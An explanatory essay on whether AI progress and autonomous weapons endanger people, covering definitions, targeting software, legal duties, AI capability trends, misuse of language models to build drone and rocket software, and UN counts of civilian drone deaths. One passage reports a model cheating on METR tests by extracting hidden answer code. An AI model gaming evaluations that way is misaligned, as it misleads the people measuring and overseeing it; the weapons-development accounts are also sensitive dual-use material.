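# Do rapid AI progress and autonomous weapons threaten human safety?

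## Remote, automated and autonomous weapons: what the terms mean

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks a target without further human action once a person has activated it. It is one of several kinds of armed machine, most of them drones, that let people attack from a distance. Some have a human pilot who steers by camera, some fly to a location that a planner chose before launch, and a few find targets with their own sensors. Such drones now dominate the battlefield in Ukraine, as Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Over the same period, artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data for tasks such as recognising objects or drawing up plans, has improved very fast. Armed forces now build it into drones and into the systems officers use to choose targets.

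Rapid AI progress and autonomous weapons endanger life in several different ways. A pilot can kill a bystander with no AI involved. Recognition software can label a tractor as a tank. Officers can approve a program's list of targets with little scrutiny. In the future, armed groups may acquire the same machines, and very capable AI systems may act against their operators' intentions. Distinguishing these dangers requires knowing which parts of an attack a person performs and which a machine performs.

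### The stages of an attack

Military writers call the steps of an attack the "kill chain". They divide it in various ways, but six stages cover it. Finding is noticing that something is there, and identifying is working out what it is. Selecting is choosing it as the target from everything in view. Approving is when someone with the authority to do so decides that the attack may go ahead. Striking is the weapon's run to the target and the explosion. Assessing is checking afterwards what the weapon hit.

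| Stage | Remotely operated drone | Pre-programmed drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon | Targeting support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Person | Person, before launch | Person | Machine | Mostly software |
| Identifying | Person | Person, before launch | Person, sometimes with software | Machine | Software proposes, person checks |
| Selecting | Person | Person, before launch | Person | Machine | Software ranks, person chooses |
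| Approving | Person | Person, before launch | Person | Person, in general terms, at activation | Person |
| Striking | Person steers | Machine flies to coordinates | Machine steers the last stretch | Machine | A separate weapon |
| Assessing | Person, by camera | Person, later | Person, often with a second drone | Person, if anyone | Person or software |

With a remotely operated weapon, a human pilot picks the target and flies the drone into it, over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Most short-range drones near a front line work like this. The enemy can jam the radio or kill the pilot, and Kramer notes that pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. Both weaknesses give an army a practical reason to hand stages of an attack over to software.

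A pre-programmed weapon flies to coordinates that its users set before launch. Long-range attack drones, which travel tens to thousands of kilometres on a one-way trip, usually work this way. People choose the target, perhaps hours before the strike, so these drones are not autonomous weapons, though they are easily mistaken for them because nobody steers them in flight. If a family moves into the targeted building after the coordinates are set, a drone that only follows coordinates will still hit it.

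Terminal guidance, or "last mile" guidance, is software that steers a weapon through the final stretch to a target a person has already chosen. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps that patch of the image centred until impact, so jamming the pilot's signal in the last seconds no longer saves the vehicle. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, worked roughly like this. A human flew the weapon and gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

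A person decides what kind of object an autonomous weapon should attack, where and for how long, then switches it on and has no further part in the attack. Such weapons don't require modern AI. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it.

A targeting support system is software that gathers intelligence, such as drone footage and intercepted signals, and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. A separate weapon, which may be an ordinary aircraft or gun, then carries out the attack. Unlike terminal guidance, which automates the last stage of an attack, this software does much of the earlier work of finding and identifying targets, and people still decide whether to strike. How good a safeguard that decision is depends on how much checking people do, which the table cannot show.

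Two other common terms are a human "in the loop", who must act before each strike can happen, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead. The same hardware can be used either way, so inspecting it does not always reveal who chose the target. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

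### Two definitions and a landmine

No definition of these weapons is generally accepted in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Two particularly influential definitions come from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, weight, sound) match a generalised description of a target. The ICRC is most concerned that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular person or object will set the weapon off, or exactly when and where. The definition excludes weapons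 that only lock on to a target someone has already defined, and software that helps people decide.

The American definition looks almost identical. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive has a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, for systems that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and terminal guidance falls into this category.

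Once a soldier has buried and armed an anti-personnel landmine, enough weight on the pressure plate sets it off. The soldier does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC considers the mine an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one. The Department of Defense directive explicitly excludes mines. The two differ more in scope than in wording, since the American definition, read on its own, would fit a mine rather well.

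If mines count as autonomous weapons, then such weapons have been killing people for generations; otherwise, the record of deaths is short and recent. Most of the current argument is about machines that move around and search for targets, and debates about drones usually use the term in that narrower sense.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is blurry too. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to argue that a person selected those targets.

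*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some merit, because a definition that looks only at the drone will miss cases in which software effectively chose the target and a person just pressed a key. But using the same term for this software and for a drone that attacks without human approval would hide an important difference, which is whether anyone had the chance to refuse.

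The text of the American directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. More than two weeks after that deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the directive's existing review of new weapons as in force.

### How software recognises a target

Most recent targeting software uses machine learning to recognise objects. Engineers collect thousands of images and label each one with what it shows, instead of writing rules such as "a tank has tracks and a turret". Kramer gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as typical labels.

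The engineers then train a model, which is essentially a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point. The formula uses that grid to calculate a score for each category. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. A training program compares each output with the correct label, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. After many repetitions, the model scores most of the training images correctly. Engineers then test it on labelled images not used in training, to see whether it has learned general patterns or only fitted the examples.

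Nobody wrote the resulting rule or can simply read it off the weights, so it is hard to predict what the model will do in new situations. This also makes updates risky, because even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, as Wood and Hamilton point out. An army that retrains its drones on last month's footage may need to test them all over again.

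In use, the model outputs a confidence score, typically a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means that the image closely resembles what the model learned to associate with tanks, not necessarily that there is a 90 per cent chance a tank is there. The score can be read as that probability only if someone has checked, in conditions like those of the battlefield, that about nine in ten of the objects scoring 0.9 are tanks. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) states that computers only compare arrays of pixels with learned patterns and do not see a child, a rifle or a broom.

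A score by itself does nothing. To get from a score to an attack, the weapon needs a threshold, a number set in advance, and a rule: if the score reaches the threshold, strike. Suppose a drone passes over three objects and its software produces these scores for "tank" (the numbers are invented):

- a tank in the open, 0.96
- a farm tractor, 0.74
- a tank under a camouflage net, 0.70

With the threshold at 0.9, the drone attacks the first tank and misses the second. With the threshold at 0.65, it attacks both tanks and the tractor. No threshold lets the drone attack both tanks and spare the tractor's driver, because the tractor scores higher than the hidden tank. Moving the threshold can reduce missed targets or wrong ones, but not both. To reduce both, the designers need a better model or other information, such as a map of where farmers are working.

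The threshold is usually one condition among several. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, uses "target profile" for the full set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A drone's profile might require a score of at least 0.9 for "tank", a location inside a marked area and a time before six in the evening. A landmine's profile is a weight. At the same score of 0.74, an autonomous weapon with a threshold of 0.65 would attack the tractor and kill the driver. A targeting support system would put a box around the tractor on somebody's screen, and that person could look again.

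### Three legal duties, and whose lives count

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality, which the ICRC traces to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires planners and commanders to take feasible steps to check the target, keep harm to civilians low, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

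A pilot with a working camera link can keep applying all three until the last seconds. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply them beforehand to every strike the weapon might make while it is active, anywhere in its area. The ICRC considers this feasible only under strict limits on targets, places and times. A warship will not have changed by the time the weapon arrives, but a soldier may have surrendered, and a house that held a command post may be an ordinary house again. American policy is looser and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the situation.

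Proportionality weighs harm to civilians, and the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. But human safety includes the safety of soldiers, such as a conscript hunted down by a drone in a trench. If a new kind of weapon kills more soldiers, those extra deaths count as harm whether or not each was lawful, and the lives of soldiers saved because a machine went forward in their place count as a benefit.

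Soldiers are also at risk from their own side's weapons. When the memorandum of June 2026 ordered the rewrite of the directive, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary of defense that a hasty revision would endanger American troops and their allies. People also endanger their own side by mistake. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. The platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Any fair test of an autonomous weapon has to compare its errors with the errors people actually make, rather than with perfect human judgment.

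### Three kinds of evidence

Recorded deaths are the firmest evidence of danger because they have names, dates and places, but their cause is often unclear. A crater does not show whether a pilot, a set of coordinates or a recognition model determined the target. Investigators may need the weapon's computer to find out, as they did after a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Counts of deaths by type of weapon therefore depend on whoever examined the wreckage, which in wartime is frequently one of the warring parties.

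Researchers can use tests to measure a system's errors and behaviour. They can show a recognition model thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes, or place an AI system in a simulated crisis and record what it does. They can repeat the test, change one condition at a time and compare the machine with people. The weakness is that test conditions differ from war. The ICRC points out that an enemy will hack, deceive and otherwise interfere with an autonomous weapon, which makes the weapon less reliable in combat than in peacetime. A low error rate on a test range is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city under attack.

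Forecasts concern events that have not happened, such as a war that starts because two automated systems react to each other, or an AI system that its operators cannot stop, so there are no cases to count. A forecast is only as strong as the trend it extends or the steps it assumes, and one that assumes many steps can be weak even when each step sounds plausible. If no one has yet died in a particular way, that is some evidence about the risk, but not much when the technology is only a year or two old.

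## How quickly advances in AI reach weapons

Talk of rapid AI progress is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The recognition software on a drone is far smaller and does one job. Almost all the usual figures for the speed of AI progress describe language models, so they don't directly measure the pace of weapons development.

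### The pace of general progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure, the task time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires experienced professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. In simplified notation:

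p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs for the task, h the time horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1. A model with a twelve-hour horizon would succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes. For an army that needs a weapon to work nearly every time, the task length at which the model reaches 99 per cent is more relevant than its time horizon.

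The horizon has grown exponentially. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected doubling time for models since 2023 as about 129 days (95 per cent interval: 104 to 158). At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, or between fivefold and elevenfold across the interval. In January, METR (2026) calculated a longer doubling time of about 196 days for the whole record, which begins with models from 2019.

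The trend in time horizons is better established than any single model's time horizon. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

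Measurements of the most capable models have become less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure robust. METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

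The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature have gained 6 points a year. A point has no everyday meaning, so for scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored about 157 in July 2026, a level the best models had reached four or five months earlier.

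AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI now accelerates research at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding as capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI's public scores also suggest acceleration, though less strongly. The top score rose by about 14 points in the thirteen months to October 2025 and by about 12 in the next eight months.

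These results all come from tests, and ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of the difference probably comes from how easily a computer can check the result. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models improve fastest where software can mark the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and lag where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

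That matters for weapons because guidance software is very easy to score. In a simulator, the drone either hits the vehicle or misses it. It is much harder to score how well software can tell whether the people beside the vehicle are soldiers.

### Why armies want the pilot out of the loop

Armies would want more automation even if language models had never improved, because the enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely operated drone. The link is weakest near the target, where the drone flies low, close to the enemy's jammers and far from its pilot. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) notes that jamming and the rapid relative motion of drone and target can make human piloting impossible over the last few hundred metres.

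Jamming, which blocks the signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one, also frequently disrupt satellite navigation in the war in Ukraine. A drone with a camera can navigate without the signal by comparing the ground below with stored images. Kramer reports that Ukrainian officials found such images on the computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

Fibre-optic cable defeats jamming, but it limits how far a drone can fly and does not protect the pilot, whom the enemy is also hunting. A pilot who steers through a camera can fly only one drone at a time, so twice as many simultaneous attacks need twice as many trained people near the front, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing.

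These pressures lead to more than one kind of weapon. If jamming cuts the link only in the final seconds, the drone needs only terminal guidance. That is not enough if the link fails much earlier or pilots are scarce, because terminal guidance still requires someone to be watching when the target comes into view. Only then does an army have a strong practical reason to let the drone choose its target. When it does, nobody can verify what the drone saw or targeted on jammed missions behind enemy lines, even afterwards, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

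### From a commercial chip to an attack drone

The first requirement is a small computer that can run a recognition model in flight. Russia's drones have used the Jetson Orin, a module from the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. In June 2025 the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Flesh published photographs of one from a downed Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*. Analysts had recently identified the same technology in the V2U, a new Russian strike drone, and concluded that it provided terminal guidance. The Shahed also carried a radio link that let an operator steer it from up to 150 kilometres away.

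About a year later, investigators found a Jetson Orin in the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antennas and picked its own target. The airframes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that moving from terminal guidance to an autonomous weapon took new software rather than a new class of chip.

Such modules are hard to keep from an army. Nvidia told Kramer that it sells the product to students, developers and startups and does not sell it in Russia, but that resellers make it widely available. If each module costs 300 dollars, modules for 10,000 drones would cost 3 million dollars, which is very little for a state at war.

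The module needs a recognition model, but developers rarely have to invent one. They can take one of the many general-purpose vision models that researchers have published and retrain it on pictures of military targets. The pictures come from drone footage that both sides in the war post online. Theft is another way to get the technology. A Russian espionage group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

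The same report contains the clearest account so far of developers using language models to develop weapons. In mid-May 2026 a small group of Russian developers, probably freelancers, began using Claude to write and test software for a swarm of short-range attack drones. They trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage and classified its detections as "enemy" or "friendly". The design would have let the drones select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. It also included software for locating the enemy's drone pilots. The practice coordinate for strikes was in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine.

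The group had run simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards before Anthropic banned its accounts. Anthropic reports no flights or attacks. The developers claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify this, and its investigators do not consider the group a state body. A handful of freelancers therefore produced much of the software for an autonomous weapon within a few months, though nobody knows whether it would have worked in the field.

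Anthropic also describes more conventional military programmes. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as an engineering team to work on guided rockets. A researcher in China, whose account had links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Ukraine's former defence minister told Kramer that his country has also tested self-targeting drones.

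Only Anthropic has the conversations behind these cases. It also has an interest in how people interpret the cases, since it argues that democracies should protect their lead in advanced chips. But its report includes some unflattering admissions, including that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni cell's requests.

### How well language models write weapons software

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models were worse at improving drone or missile software. The company's own simulations give some idea of the current level. One of them tests terminal guidance, with a small drone starting 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle already marked with a box in the first camera frame. The language model writes the flight software but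 does not fly the drone. Each trial has twelve launches, and the model sees the result of each one and revises the code before the next.

| Model | Hits on a parked, easily visible car | Hits on a car at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
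| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Only Opus 5 hit a drab car that blended into its surroundings, and it did so on 8 per cent of launches. No model coped consistently with simple countermeasures such as camouflage, evasive driving and decoys. In a separate navigation test, Anthropic cut off the simulated satellite signal, and Opus 5 guided about a third of its flights to within five metres of the destination. Every model did badly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position.

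The models worked without internet access or a human partner, so a competent engineer using one would probably do better. But the simulated world was much simpler than a real road, so the results may overstate how well the models would perform on one.

The ranking also shows that general progress and military skill are only loosely connected. Kimi K3 is about four points behind Opus 5 on Epoch AI's index, less than four months of progress at the recent rate, but it hit the parked car 15 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Opus 5. A small general improvement can be enough to make a model's code start working, and the average pace of progress is little help in predicting when that will happen.

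Working with Anthropic, Andon Labs had 15 AI models from three developers write software for a drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Newer models got steadily further. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched a team of people using AI tools on four of the five parts of the task in at least one simulated run, but it averaged only three. Models generally took about six months to go from doing something once to doing it consistently. When Fable 5's software flew a real drone, it followed a person well, but it also misidentified a wall as a doorway and flew the drone into it.

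### What slows the transfer

The most capable models run on large computers in data centres. Jamming makes autonomy attractive because it cuts a drone's radio link, but without that link the drone cannot use these models. The software that decides the attack has to fit on a small onboard module, which shares the drone's limited weight, power and budget with the battery and the explosive. The Russian freelancers planned to put a small language model on board, and their design suggests this was the reason. Progress in the largest models therefore reaches cheap drones indirectly, through better code written before launch and through smaller models that gradually become capable of what once required larger ones.

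Realistic tests are scarce and slow. Developers can run a simulator thousands of times overnight, but they cannot do the same with rockets. The Yemeni cell fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed. Within hours, its members returned to Claude to ask why, so AI shortened the gap between tests but did not remove the need for them. Combat footage is also limited to the vehicles, seasons and landscapes of one war, so a model trained on it may do badly elsewhere.

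Regular armies must also go through procurement, the process of specifying, testing, approving and buying a weapon. Some of that work is paperwork, which AI does quickly. A user in China whom Anthropic links to the defence industry had Claude write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, then act as a hostile reviewer and improve it draft by draft. AI offers no similar shortcut for live firing trials, factory production or troop training. Manufacturing and materials also limit small groups, which can now get expert software far more easily than explosives or a production line.

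Safeguards at AI companies slightly slow the spread of AI advances to weapons. After finding these cases, Anthropic banned the accounts and added filters for weapons work. But the Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, and the Chinese researcher was running another model on an internal network. Account bans and company filters also do not stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

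### From faster AI to more dangerous weapons

Weapons that use AI do not necessarily become more dangerous as fast as AI improves. A time horizon seven times longer does not produce a drone that kills seven times as many people. The number of deaths depends on how many drones an army can build and launch, how much explosive they carry, what defences they meet and whom the army chooses to attack, none of which follows METR's curve.

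The order of events also suggests that a slowdown in frontier AI would do less to limit cheap drones than its supporters may hope. Israel's Harpy attacked radars on its own three decades ago. Russian drones were carrying Jetson modules and machine vision by June 2025, when, according to Klein, language models were still noticeably worse at this kind of engineering. If every leading AI company had stopped work that summer, Russia would still have had the chip, published vision software, the footage and its own engineers. It might well have built an autonomous drone anyway, perhaps later.

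Progress in frontier AI probably matters more for who can build such weapons and how quickly they can adapt them. Guidance engineers used to be rare and expensive. If a small team can get most of that skill by paying for access to an AI model, more groups can try to build these weapons, and an army whose drones fail against a new kind of decoy can revise the software in days instead of months. Camouflage that works against every model today may then soon stop working, though defenders can use the same models to design better decoys.

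The largest models are also more useful for finding targets than for flying drones, because an analyst's computer does not have to fit inside a drone. Anthropic tested how well models could work out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed about 24 per cent of the pictures within one kilometre. On a separate task, it took about 11 minutes to analyse a set of simulated social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. A kilometre is much too coarse for a strike, and the photograph test did not involve locating anyone in real time on a battlefield. But the results do mean that people who were safe mainly because searching for them took too much work have lost some of that protection.

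Accuracy and judgment are likely to improve at different speeds, so a drone may become very good at hitting targets well before it becomes good at choosing them. Developers can score a near miss in a simulator and train or revise the software until it hits. They have no comparable way to score the software's judgment of whether a man running towards a damaged vehicle is a fighter or has come to pull someone out.

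## Deaths caused by remotely operated and pre-programmed drones

Between January and October 2026, drones killed more civilians in Sudan than all other weapons combined. In Ukraine, short-range drones killed more than twice as many civilians in 2025 as in 2024, and they have killed still more in 2026. UN investigators check each case, so these deaths are the best-measured harm from drones. As far as anyone has established, people chose almost all the targets, either through a camera or by setting coordinates before launch.

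### The count in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, a team from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sorts civilian deaths by the weapon that caused them. Short-range drones caused very few casualties in 2022. The mission counted 226 civilians killed by these drones in 2024 and 580 in 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026). The drones killed 418 of the 1,396 civilians killed in the war in the first half of 2026, according to Farge's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026).

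| Period | Civilians killed | By short-range drones | Share | By everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,088 | 226 | 11% | 1,862 |
| 2025 | 2,514 | 580 | 23% | 1,934 |
| January–June 2025 | 1,122 | 218 | 19% | 904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,396 | 418 | 30% | 978 |
| July 2026 | 437 | 111 | 25% | 326 |
| October 2026 | 372 | 68 | 18% | 304 |

The July figure is the highest for short-range drones in any month of the war. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) takes it from the mission's monthly report. The October figure comes from the mission's update, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), which suggests that a local ceasefire near Oleshky, in Kherson region, may partly explain a lower toll there. While that ceasefire held, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, only from mines. Short-range drones killed 597 civilians in the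 first ten months of 2026, not counting August and September, which is more than in all of 2025.

All weapons together killed at least 2,957 civilians in Ukraine from January to October 2026, 39 per cent more than the 2,127 killed in the same months of 2025. The mission reports a 63 per cent rise, but that figure covers casualties, which in UN usage means the dead and the injured together.

Long-range weapons kill more civilians in Ukraine than short-range drones do. In October they killed 177, more than twice as many. The monthly updates give a single total for long-range attack drones and cruise and ballistic missiles, so attributing all of those deaths to drones overstates the drones' part. On the night of 6 September 2025, Russia reportedly launched 810 long-range drones and 13 missiles, and at least five civilians died, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2025).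 OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) records that on 31 July 2025 a reported 317 drones and missiles killed 31 people in Kyiv, where a cruise missile destroyed an entire section of an apartment building. A missile probably kills far more people per launch than a drone does, but two nights are too few to estimate each weapon's share of the deaths.

Drones can also contribute to deaths from missiles. OHCHR found that Russian forces sometimes launched cruise missiles just after the alert for a mass drone attack had ended, when people were leaving the shelters.

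### The count in Sudan

The Sudanese Armed Forces and the Rapid Support Forces, a rival armed group, have been at war since April 2023, and both use drones. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) confirmed at least 1,390 civilian deaths in Sudan in the first half of 2026 and attributed more than 80 per cent of them to drone strikes. It confirmed another 840 from July to October, close to 520 of them from drones. Over the ten months, drones accounted for more than 1,630 of at least 2,230 confirmed civilian deaths, or nearly three-quarters, according to a UN press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

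OHCHR counted at least 39 drone attacks on markets in the first half of the year, more than on any other target it listed. It also counted 20 attacks on civilian vehicles, 17 on fuel depots or tankers and 16 on health facilities. More than two-thirds of the casualties were in the Kordofan region, and most of the rest were in Darfur. The published totals do not separate small drones from large ones, or piloted drones from those that fly to coordinates, so they cannot be compared with Ukraine's by drone type.

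### How the UN checks a death, and why the counts are minimums

The mission in Ukraine keeps a record for each casualty. It accepts a record only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the facts are as described, meaning that the verified information would persuade an ordinarily prudent observer. The investigators compare photographs, video, forensic reports, court documents and hospital data, according to OHCHR's *Ukraine* (2022), and revise the figures as more evidence comes in. They also visit sites and interview survivors. In the six months to November 2025, the mission made 185 field visits and interviewed 1,830 people across all its work, which also covers how prisoners are treated.

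The first count of civilian deaths tends to rise because checking takes time. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2025) first reported 232 civilian deaths for June 2025, and a year later the figure was 249. OHCHR first reported 274 for May 2026 in its update for that month, and the figure was 282 by July.

Other deaths may never be counted. Russia does not let the mission into occupied territory, and people there are often afraid to speak by phone in case someone is listening. In April 2023, OHCHR had counted 8,490 civilian deaths but believed the true total was considerably higher, partly because information was missing from Mariupol and other cities that had seen intense fighting, according to RFE/RL's *Civilian Death Toll In Ukraine At Least 8,500* (2023). The Ukrainian totals also leave out Russia, where the authorities reported 250 civilian deaths in the first half of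 2026. The mission has been unable to verify most Russian claims.

Investigators in Sudan face a similar problem. An OHCHR report on the first half of 2025 draws on regular monitoring and on interviews with victims, survivors and witnesses. The war makes both difficult, and OHCHR also describes people who did not report abuses because they had good reason to fear retaliation. It expects the real toll to be higher than the one it has confirmed.

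The count of all deaths is a minimum, but the count for a single weapon could be too high, because an investigator might mistake a mortar fragment for part of a drone and attribute the death to the wrong weapon. Such mistakes could hardly explain the rise in deaths attributed to short-range drones in Ukraine, from very few in 2022 to 580 in 2025.

### How a cheap drone kills

A short-range drone usually carries a small explosive, such as a grenade or mortar shell, and does less damage than an artillery round or missile. In UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), Danielle Bell, who heads the monitoring mission, attributed the death toll to the scale and increasing frequency of the attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry bought thousands of camera-guided drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, enough that a pilot can use one on a single car.

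The mission's *Deadly Drones* (2025) is the most detailed account of how pilots use these drones. It covers 3,030 civilian casualties up to April 2025, including 395 deaths, and draws on more than 100 videos from Russian drones in Kherson region. Over about a year, the drones' reach grew from around 10 to around 30 kilometres from the front line, putting more villages and the roads out of them within range. Newer versions also resist jamming better and can enter a city without setting off an air-raid alert.

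A drone's battery lasts about an hour, which gives the pilot time to search. In the videos, pilots scanned a large area, followed a moving car, and then dropped a munition on it or flew the drone into it. Sometimes they appeared to attack the first car they saw. Other pilots followed buses along their regular routes and dropped explosives through the ventilation window in the roof. An April 2025 attack on a bus carrying workers to a processing plant in Marhanets killed ten people and injured 57.

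Unlike an artillery shell, a drone that drops munitions can stay above its victims and attack them again. In October 2024, a drone in Kharkiv region dropped an explosive on a couple in their sixties who were gathering hay, then dropped a second as they lay wounded. The couple survived. Elsewhere in the region, a man pretended to be dead so that the pilot of the drone above him would not drop another explosive.

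Drones also endanger people who help the injured. By April 2025 the mission had documented at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency workers in government-held territory. In Antonivka, a settlement on the edge of Kherson city, a drone killed a paramedic while medical staff were treating three people injured by another drone the day before. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, describes such repeat strikes as a wider pattern that kills responders and deters others from coming.

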